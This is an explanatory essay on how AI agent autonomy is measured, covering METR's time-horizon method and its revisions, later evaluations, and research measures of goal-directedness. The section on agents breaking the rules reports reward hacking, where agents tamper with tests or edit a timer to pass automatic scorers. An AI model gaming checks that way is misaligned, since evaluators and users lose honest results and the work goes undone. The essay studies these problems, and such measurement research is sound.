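An agent that needs no supervision may still be unable to finish a difficult task. To find out how much an agent can do alone, testers need tasks of varying difficulty, which they often grade by how long skilled people take to finish them. METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of this kind, uses this approach for software tasks.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

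METR begins with a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The current suite has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks, according to a reanalysis by two Berkeley statisticians, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). The tasks range from looking up a fact to training a classifier, and each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

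METR then pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. Usually about four people attempt each task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one engineer takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is four hours, while the ordinary average would be five. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable time, for example because too few people succeeded, so it relies on an expert's estimate.

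Next, agents attempt the same tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, testers choose a scaffold for the model and adjust it on a small set of practice tasks, which is a form of elicitation. They then run the agent six times on each task in the full suite. Nobody helps it, and each run counts as a success or a failure.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's results. With task lengths measured in doublings, the curve is

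p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where p(t) is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes people a time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The logarithm makes a step from one hour to two count the same as a step from eight hours to sixteen. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. The fitting procedure looks for the h and β that make the observed results most probable. It gives each task less weight if it belongs to a large family, so that twenty similar tasks don't dominate the estimate.

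Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Each halving of the task's length adds 0.6 to the logarithm of the odds, so the task has to be 1.39 ÷ 0.6, or 2.31, halvings shorter than 8 hours. That makes it about five times shorter, which puts the 80% horizon at about 1.6 hours. (METR writes the formula with natural logarithms, in which the same slope would be 0.87.)

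| Time the task takes people | Agent's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 95% |
| 1 hour | 86% |
| 1.6 hours | 80% |
| 4 hours | 65% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 35% |
| 32 hours | 23% |

The horizon therefore depends heavily on the choice of a 50% success rate. On the same curve, the 99% horizon is about two and a half minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

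### What the number means

The time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the agent runs. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an agent with an 8-hour horizon may finish an 8-hour task in an hour or two.

METR doesn't count a series of short jobs as one long task. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where every repair reveals another fault and understanding the next step requires remembering what has already failed.

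An agent's 50% horizon describes its average success rate on tasks of that length, and its chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would therefore have made no difference on most tasks near the horizon. Someone with a two-hour job would need to consider the kind of work as well as the horizon to judge whether the agent is likely to finish it.

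The people who set the times also knew less about the work than an ordinary employee would. Like a new hire or a freelancer, they didn't know the code or what had been said in earlier conversations. METR thinks its task lengths probably overestimate how long an expert would need in a familiar setting. An engineer who built the shop's order system might fix in one hour what takes a contractor six, in which case an agent with a six-hour horizon would save that engineer only an hour of work.

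### Seven-month doublings and a revised suite

METR first published its results in March 2025. From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then new, had a horizon of just under an hour, compared with a few minutes for GPT-4, released two years earlier.

*Time Horizon 1.1* describes METR's January 2026 revision of the suite. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because the old versions were confusing or had scoring errors. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests to different software. The table gives horizons in minutes under both suites, with confidence intervals in brackets.

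| Model | Original suite | Revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

Since the older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, progress looked faster. The doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models since 2024. The models themselves hadn't changed, and METR attributes most of the difference to the new mix of tasks. It acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for selecting them. The suite is a collection of tasks that METR could build and check, not a random sample of software work, so there is no true horizon for "software" that estimates would approach as the suite grew.

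In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much the trend depends on METR's statistics. Allowing for errors in the human times changed the doubling times by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less stable. An error in the task lengths as large as the usual spread between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task is really half as long as METR thinks, for example, every model's horizon halves but the rate of growth stays the same. The rate could still be biased if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, because their quick times would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test for this.

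Nguyen and Fithian question METR's assumption that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. When they let the data determine the relationship, difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, though it rose steadily elsewhere. So a model that moves from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one has improved much less than a model that moves from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both horizons grew tenfold. This weakens the measure's construct validity, particularly for older models. The horizons still follow an exponential trend, which Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute.

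### The suite runs out of hard tasks

By early 2026, the best models could complete most of METR's test tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 came out about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By March, she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative, though she didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally.

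The interval is wide because few tasks are too hard for the agent. METR calculates it by drawing many random samples of task families, tasks and attempts from its data and refitting the curve to each one. If a sample omits a few of the hardest tasks, the rest give little evidence of where the agent starts to fail. Also, people had been timed completing only five of the 31 longest tasks, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

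In March 2026, METR published an analysis of how much these estimates depend on its own choices, after finding that a term in the fitting procedure had made all the curves slightly too shallow. Removing the term lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Switching to other choices that seem just as reasonable changed the estimates more. Only about 15% of the tasks are public, but leaving them out reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to just over 7. Four public tasks that reward optimising a program accounted for most of the drop. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and Opus 4.6 does seem unusually good at optimisation, so the higher figure may be right.

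In the same analysis, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The agent's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had only improved. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve slope gently, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve could be steeper and follow the results on hard tasks more closely. The 80% horizon rose from a little over one hour to more than two.

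Possible corrections could lower or raise the estimated horizons. METR thought that correcting for noise in the task lengths might lower the best models' horizons by around 30%, though the reduction could also be zero or about 60%. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that someone gives up on after nine hours is probably longer than the successful times suggest.

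On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. An estimate above 16 hours still shows that a model is very capable, but it doesn't support a claim that one model is twice as capable as another.

### When agents break the rules

An automatic scorer checks the result of a run but may miss how the agent got it. For example, an agent told to make a program faster might edit the timer instead. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent gets the score without doing the task. METR looks for suspicious runs by hand and with language models and keyword searches, and human reviewers decide whether to change the score.

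One estimate from June 2026 depended on how the evaluators scored runs in which the model had broken the rules. For example, suppose an agent makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks and the scorer passes six, but the agent tampered with the test in two of those six. The success rate is 60% if the evaluators accept all six, 40% if they count the two as failures, and 50% (four out of eight) if they exclude the two. A curve with a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length then gives horizons of about 26, 10 and 16 hours, respectively.

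Each way of scoring tampered runs can be defended for some purpose. Someone who wants to use the agent for work should count them as failures, because the work wasn't done. Someone who wants to know what the agent can do might discard them, since an agent that took a shortcut may also have been able to finish honestly. Counting them as successes is the hardest to justify, although finding a flaw in a test takes some skill. The main difficulty is that tampering reflects a propensity, while the time horizon is meant to measure a capability. When a model often takes shortcuts, no scoring rule can determine how it would have done if it had tried the task as intended.

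### METR's later evaluations

In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to set a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved before, and METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to set a bound by testing alone. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. METR thought it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

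METR's September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR added a few tests, including a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model quickly and a task that requires open-ended research and a written report. METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (2026), later that month, used five tasks, including one on the quality of conceptual arguments. According to METR's November evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 (2026), the model was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be verified, but probably couldn't fully automate AI research and development.

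These assessments cover more than a time horizon can, but outsiders will find them harder to check because they can't repeat the interviews. Anyone could refit the time-horizon curve to METR's published data, as Nguyen and Fithian did. Anthropic also supplied much of the evidence for the assessments and could review and edit the summaries before METR approved the final text. METR did this work unpaid and discloses the arrangement.

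METR updated its methods more broadly on November 20, 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others that are more open-ended, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still improving exponentially on work that a program can check.

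Models did less well on work that needs judgement. In one task, they designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers graded the designs. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while those of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar", though Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

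A likely reason for the difference is that developers can use reinforcement learning most easily where a program can check the answer, and nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice. The open-ended tasks are therefore a valuable addition, but they again require human graders, whose standards may vary. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

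### Real work inside AI companies

Agents with time horizons above 16 hours often fail at three-hour jobs, so the time horizon does not measure how much real work an agent can do alone. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI's researchers use coding agents, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives some of the results. Agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own. Their success evidently depended a great deal on the kind of task. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs a trained model.

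Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do. METR had no measured horizons for the latest models, so he estimated their 80% horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For the same models, these estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. He also estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model of September 2026, which he put at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

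An 80% horizon of twelve minutes and a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours could describe the same agent, even though the first sounds much worse. When an agent's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, its 80% horizon is far shorter than its 50% horizon. On METR's own suite, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was only about a tenth of its 50% horizon. The choice of fitted curve also matters most at the 80% level, where METR found that reasonable alternatives could double the horizon for recent models. Naam's exact ratios depend on a chain of estimates, and his larger ones compare the companies' internal agents with the best model available anywhere. He discusses several objections, including that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible.

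The gap is probably real, though its size is uncertain. METR has long said that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work because they have clear instructions, require little interaction with other people and produce results that a program can score. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Naam is right that people shouldn't read METR's chart as a forecast of how long an agent can be left with an ordinary job, and METR's own description of the measure doesn't support that reading.

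An agent that works alone also has to decide when its work is good enough to hand over. On METR's coding tasks, it can often check by running the program, but it can't check a research report that way. An agent that overrates its own report will stop too early, and giving it more time won't help.

### Complexity instead of time

A definition proposed in March 2026 equates an agent's autonomy with the most complex class of task it completes reliably, and does not take human time into account. In the online shop, the classes might be, from simplest to most complex, restarting a program, repairing a known fault, and tracing a fault that nobody has seen before. An agent that reliably manages the first two but not the third has autonomy at the level of repairing known faults.

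This has an advantage over the time horizon, because long tasks aren't always complex. Correcting 4,000 product descriptions by hand would take the owner several days, though each correction is simple. Finding out why two programs occasionally block each other might take only an hour but be much harder. METR avoids the first kind of task by excluding work that splits into independent pieces, but Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes shows that even within its suite, a longer task isn't always harder.

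For people who depend on an agent, "reliably" is also a better standard than a 50% success rate. A shop can't use an agent that loses the order system every other night. But "reliably" has to be defined as a specific success rate, and the agent's level depends heavily on which rate is chosen. In the worked example above, the level would be 8 hours at 50%, 1.6 hours at 80% and a few minutes at 99%.

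The larger difficulty is ordering the classes by complexity. The time a task takes a human is an imperfect guide to its complexity, but two testers who measure it will roughly agree. Without it, somebody has to decide whether tracing a new fault is more complex than negotiating with a supplier, and the answer may differ for people and models. OpenAI's agents did well at checking training runs and poorly at inference code, and anyone using a single scale of complexity would have to explain such a gap or hide it. Time horizons seem better for tracking progress across many models, while the complexity measure could be more useful to a company that has a few well-defined classes of work and knows which errors it can tolerate.

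### Autonomy, or capability under autonomous conditions

METR says its method measures the "autonomous capabilities" of models. The word "autonomous" arguably adds something important, though how much isn't obvious. An agent can succeed at a short task by knowing the answer, but in a long one it has to make a plan, remember what it tried, and notice and recover from early mistakes, which a supervisor would otherwise help it do. An agent that can finish a 10-hour repair alone doesn't need a supervisor during the repair, and that is much of what people want to know when they ask how autonomous it is.

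Tests of what an agent can finish without help measure its capability while holding its autonomy fixed, just as an exam taken alone measures what a student knows. Every agent in METR's suite works alone and cannot ask for help. The tasks come with goals and clear instructions, and testers adjust the scaffold beforehand to get the model's best performance. The score therefore can't show whether, in ordinary use, the agent would stop to ask before each step or start anything unasked. In Anthropic's usage data, people and agents often settled these matters together during the work.

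The time horizon and the complexity measure both measure what agents are capable of, not how often they ask for help. Two agents with the same 8-hour horizon could behave quite differently when working in a shop, with one waking the owner every ten minutes and the other never doing so.

A model's horizon can grow because the model gets better at planning, checking and recovering from mistakes, or simply because it makes fewer coding mistakes and has less to recover from. The argument for calling the horizon a measure of autonomy is that long tasks demand planning, checking and recovery, while short ones mostly don't. But these abilities are different from knowing how to write code, and an agent could be an excellent programmer and poor at all of them.

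Testers could separate technical skill from self-direction by measuring each agent's horizon twice, once alone and once with a helper. The helper could choose between plans the agent proposes and tell it when a result looks wrong, but could not write code or supply missing knowledge. Suppose two agents each have a horizon of 8 hours alone, which would put them at the same point on METR's chart. If help raises one agent's horizon to 30 hours and the other's to only 9, the first has the technical skill for much longer tasks but lacks the ability to direct itself through them, while the second directs itself about as well as its skill allows.

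## Goal-directedness: whether a model uses the abilities it has

Ordinary benchmarks give an agent the same score whether it lacked an ability or had it and didn't use it, but the two failures need different fixes. If the shop agent never checked the orders because it couldn't read the order log, the owner needs a better model or a better tool. If it could read the log but stopped early, clearer instructions might be enough.

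In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) tried to measure goal-directedness, which they define as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal".

### Performance relative to ability

The measure compares how well an agent did with how well it would have done by using its abilities fully:

GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_full − R_random)

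R is the return, or total reward on the task, averaged over many runs. If the task is to build a tower, the return is the tower's height. R_actual is what the agent achieved, R_random is what it would achieve by acting at random, and R_full is the best an agent with its abilities could achieve. A score of 1 means full goal-directedness, and 0 means the agent did no better than chance. A score above 1 would mean the testers had underestimated the agent's abilities.

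Suppose four blocks are 8.8, 8.2, 7.2 and 5.8 cm tall, and an agent has to stack two of them into the tallest possible tower. It can measure the blocks, but the readings are noisy. A random pair averages 15.0 cm, and the best pair gives 17.0 cm. Two models each average 16.2 cm.

The testers then check how accurately each model can measure a block when that is its only task. With its measurement errors, the first model would find the best pair four times in five and otherwise choose the second-best pair, which gives 16.0 cm. It would therefore average 16.8 cm if it used its full ability. The second model measures accurately enough to find the best pair every time.

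| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 15.0 cm | 15.0 cm |
| Actual tower | 16.2 cm | 16.2 cm |
| Tower at full use of ability | 16.8 cm | 17.0 cm |
| Goal-directedness | 1.2 ÷ 1.8 = 0.67 | 1.2 ÷ 2.0 = 0.60 |

A benchmark of tower heights would rank the models equal, even though the second left more of its ability unused.

The score becomes unstable when a model's abilities are barely better than chance. If a model could reach only 15.3 cm at its best, a one-millimetre change in the height of the tower it actually built would move its score by a third. The measure therefore works best on tasks where ability makes a large difference.

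### The blocks experiment

Everitt and colleagues tested models in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. Each reading of a block's height had a standard deviation of 10% of the true height, or 0.8 cm for an 8 cm block. Averaging four readings of that block halves the standard deviation to 0.4 cm. The researchers told the models that the readings were noisy, that repeating them would help and that they could take any number of them.

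Each of the four main tasks combines abilities that the researchers also tested separately.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Listing the possible divisions, evaluating them, picking the best |
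| Plan and execute | Find the best division and build it | The same, plus building a requested pair of towers |
| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights | All of the above |

In the plan-and-execute task, each action had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and each reply from the environment had a 20% chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. Resisting distraction is one sign of goal-directed behaviour in people.

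The researchers ran 10,000 simulations to estimate R_full for information gathering. In each, they took a set of true block heights, added errors drawn from the model's results on the height-estimation test, chose the two blocks that then looked tallest, and recorded the true height of the tower those blocks would make. The other tasks used longer versions of the same procedure.

They ran eight models in March and April 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 30 random starting points for each combination of task and number of blocks. They left out runs that didn't finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. Most of these runs came from the smaller models, so leaving them out may have made those models look slightly better than they are.

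No model was clearly fully goal-directed on information gathering or on the combined task, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that full goal-directedness was within the margin of error. The problems are small, since five blocks can be divided into two towers in only 15 ways.

The models fell short most often in measuring. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the larger task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, but went ahead without them and built towers that were not the best possible.

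Taking fewer readings isn't always a failure. In another run, the same model measured four blocks once, saw that two looked tallest, measured only those two again and built the best tower with ten readings in total. This was sensible, because the task requires knowing which blocks are tallest, not how tall the others are. The formula doesn't penalise this approach, since the score depends only on the height of the tower. Most models, however, took fewer readings and built worse towers.

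A model might also do worse on a larger task because it has to keep track of more text. To check, the researchers led the three Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single long conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the same work themselves, so length alone doesn't explain the shortfall.

Goal-directedness also differed from performance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building requested towers when that was the only task, but did no better than other models on the plan-and-execute task, which lowered their goal-directedness scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash also made mistakes on the plan-and-execute task, but they scored very high because they made about as many as expected from their results on its separate parts.

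The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar on a test of persistence, in which a tower of up to 15 blocks kept falling and the agent could rebuild it or give up, though the Gemini models didn't fit the pattern there. Everitt and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that goal-directedness is a property of the model, not the task. The evidence is suggestive, but all the tasks involve stacking or measuring blocks, and the researchers say they would ideally want hundreds of tasks across dozens of domains.

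### Encouragement and discouragement

Encouragement might bring out a model's unused ability. When Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" on the information-gathering task, it built better towers. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made its towers worse. Even with encouragement, its performance remained far below what its measuring ability allowed.

A larger study found that discouragement affects models more reliably than encouragement does. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) added short prefixes to a wide range of tasks for five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. One prefix promised a $1,000 reward, and another said the task was probably too difficult and there was no point in trying hard. The discouraging prefixes consistently reduced the effort, quality and length of responses, as judged partly by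 another language model. The encouraging prefixes helped only some models.

Instruction-following may explain this asymmetry. Telling a model that there is no point in trying hard is close to instructing it not to try hard, and developers train models to follow instructions. A promise of money contains no instruction about how to do the work. The drop after discouragement may therefore reflect obedience rather than a loss of anything like motivation. Developers can easily lower a model's use of its abilities with a prompt, but they can't rely on a prompt to raise it.

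### Newer models

The scores are for models from early 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Everitt and colleagues also tried reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. These models often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them, which made systematic testing difficult. Later tests of reasoning models have used other tasks, so they don't update the scores, but they show whether the same kind of shortfall persists.

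A model can fail to use abilities it has, at least when it has several things to do at once. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) selected questions that a model answered correctly three times out of three on their own, then put three to twenty of them, unchanged, into a single prompt. Accuracy fell by more than the models' error rates on single questions would predict. Claude Opus 5 lost about seven percentage points on difficult science questions when it received ten together.

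The models had cut their reasoning without being asked to, even though they were nowhere near the limit on how much text they could handle. In a prompt with k questions, the median amount of reasoning per question, across models and sets of questions, was roughly k^−0.54 of what the model used when asked that question alone. With ten questions, each got about 29% as much. The models still answered easy questions correctly because they had been using more reasoning than those questions needed, but they often failed questions that required long reasoning.

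This closely resembles the blocks result, with reasoning in place of readings. But the questions were unrelated, so the models were not neglecting one step of a larger goal. Li and colleagues also give a different explanation, that the models budget their effort poorly. Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, a model that can answer a question but doesn't is less than fully goal-directed. But dividing effort sensibly among ten questions may be a separate ability that these models lack. If the testers counted it among a model's abilities, R_full would be lower and the same behaviour would earn a higher score. Testers therefore have to decide which abilities to include before the formula can separate ability from its use.

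More reasoning effort doesn't always lead a model to use its abilities more fully. Many models now have a setting for how much they reason, and *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) compared these settings in eight models. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, every model failed some tasks at its highest setting that it had solved at its lowest, though models often solved more tasks overall at higher settings. Some of these reversals may be luck, since agents' results vary from run to run. Still, testers can't find R_full just by setting effort to the maximum.

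### Predicting behaviour by supposing a goal

Everitt and colleagues need to know what an agent can do before they can say how goal-directed it is. In an older approach, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, we check only whether assuming that a system has a goal helps us predict what it does. Dennett distinguished several ways of explaining behaviour. In the physical stance, we predict a system's behaviour from its construction and the laws of physics. In the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent and predict that it will act on its beliefs to satisfy its desires.

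*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, so physics gives a better explanation. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. For a network that plays Go, a mechanical description would be a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

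They turned this into a test that compares two explanations of the same behaviour. A device maps what it observes directly to an action. An agent chooses actions that serve some goal, with occasional errors. If both explanations are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

The test case was a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device explanation was that the triangle chose each move from its previous move and the cell in front of it, while the agent explanation was that it was heading for one of the balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation made its path about 940 times as probable as the device explanation did. When it ran in circles, the device explanation fit its path much better. A triangle that took 66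 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, still counted as an agent because the device explanation fit its path even less well than the agent explanation did.

A triangle that followed the walls counted as a device. The researchers had allowed only four goals, one for each balloon, and had not included avoiding walls, which one might also see as the triangle's goal. The classification always depends on which goals and mechanisms the observer considers.

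In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that this test covers only what a system actually does. If a rock happens to plug a pipe perfectly, its behaviour fits the goal of stopping the water as well as any behaviour could. But the rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues propose that agents are systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

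Their example is a mouse on the middle square of three. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so 25% of the time the mouse slips and goes the opposite way. If it sets off to the right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips 75% of the time, it has to set off to the left to have the same 0.70 chance. A mouse that learns about the ice and switches direction is responding to the consequences of its actions, while a mouse that always sets off to the right did well on the original ice only by luck.

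Kenton and colleagues build a method for discovering agents from such experiments. The experimenter changes how one part of a system works, gives the rest time to adapt, and records which other parts behave differently. Repeating this for every part produces a map of which parts respond to which. An algorithm then uses the map to identify which variables are decisions and which are the objectives those decisions serve.

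The method gives an odd result for trained systems. A program that learned a game by reinforcement learning usually won't adapt if the rules change after training, so it isn't an agent by this definition, though the training process that produced it is. Similarly, a thermostat is an agent only when considered together with its designers. But a capable language model, if told in a prompt that a command now does the opposite of what it used to, can often adjust at once without any change to its weights. That arguably makes the model itself an agent for changes it can read about.

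### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) presents the most fully developed measure of this kind. It quantifies how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that the system pursues a particular goal than by assuming that it acts at random.

The goal takes the form of a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. A goal alone doesn't predict behaviour, because a system may pursue it well or badly. So MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success and, for each one, take the most random behaviour that achieves it. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, which explains the name.) This adds no assumption about the system beyond the goal and how well it does. For a single decision, the predicted probability of action a in situation s is

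p_β(a | s) = e^(β·U(a, s)) / Σ e^(β·U(a′, s))

where U is the expected utility of an action and the sum runs over all the available actions a′. The number β says how strongly utility guides the choice. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain. The measure is then

MEG = max over β of the average of [ln p_β(a | s) − ln(1/n)]

where n is the number of available actions and the average covers the situations that the system meets and the actions it takes in them. The first logarithm is high when the goal predicts the actions well, and the second is the score of a random guess. For a series of decisions, one adds up the terms and lets U include the value of later steps.

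For example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The β that predicts the mouse best is ln 2, or about 0.69, which makes the predicted chance of going towards the cheese, e^β / (e^β + e^−β), equal to 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability predicted for the mouse's actual move is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese.

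| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 95% | 0.49 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

The score in the last row is deliberate, because a mouse that always avoids the cheese is as predictable as one that always finds it, and its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

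Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the measure, because β halves to compensate. A system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions and options, since a longer record offers more evidence. If nobody knows the goal, researchers can search through many utility functions for the one that best predicts the system's behavior.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small simulated world with a cliff and a goal square. Scores fell when they made the behaviour more random, as one would hope. Scores also fell when they enlarged the goal to as many as four squares, even though the behaviour was optimal each time, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of aiming at it.

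The measure's main weakness is that it mixes ability with the use of that ability. Everitt, who helped to develop it, makes this criticism in his later work with Gârbacea and colleagues. For example, one mouse might always follow its nose, which is wrong one time in five, while another has a perfect nose but wanders off one time in five. Both reach the cheese 80% of the time, so both score 0.19. Only the formula that allows for ability distinguishes them. The first mouse scores (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5) = 1, and the second, which doesn't always use its ability, scores (0.8 − 0.5) / (1.0 − 0.5) = 0.6.

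Maximum-entropy goal-directedness is also hard to apply to language models. The tester has to choose which outcomes the goal might concern. Text is a poor choice, because any system that always gives the same output in the same situation can be predicted perfectly by supposing that its goal is to produce exactly that output. An outcome in the world, such as whether the shop's orders are going through, would be better. The tester would also need to run alternative behaviours in the same environment, and the calculation may be impractical for large problems.

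### Looking inside the model

Behaviour alone may not show whether a system missed its goal because it misread the situation. Some researchers therefore examine a network's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it runs.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, start from a comparison like Orseau and colleagues'. They ask how much more likely a behaviour would be if it was optimised for a randomly chosen reward than if it was picked at random. They train a classifier on examples of both kinds to estimate the probability p that the behaviour came from optimisation. The score is p / (1 − p), so a behaviour with p = 0.9 scores 9. In small artificial environments, the measure gave high scores to behaviours that kept more options open and avoided standing still.

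They then extended the idea to the language model LLaMA-2-7B. Optimising for rare rewards should require more foresight, so they fine-tuned some copies of the model on feedback about one word-piece in each text and others on feedback about all of them. A classifier could distinguish the two groups by their activations, even on a set of mathematics problems that it hadn't trained on. This shows that the training left a recognisable trace, but the experiment didn't test whether the copies behaved differently when they had a goal, so it is an assumption that the trace is related to pursuing goals.

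Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) connect activations to behaviour more directly in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, find its way across grids to a goal square. On 7 by 7 grids, 97% of its moves were optimal, compared with 79% on 15 by 15 grids. They then trained small classifiers to reconstruct, from the activations, where the model represented itself, the goal and the walls as being.

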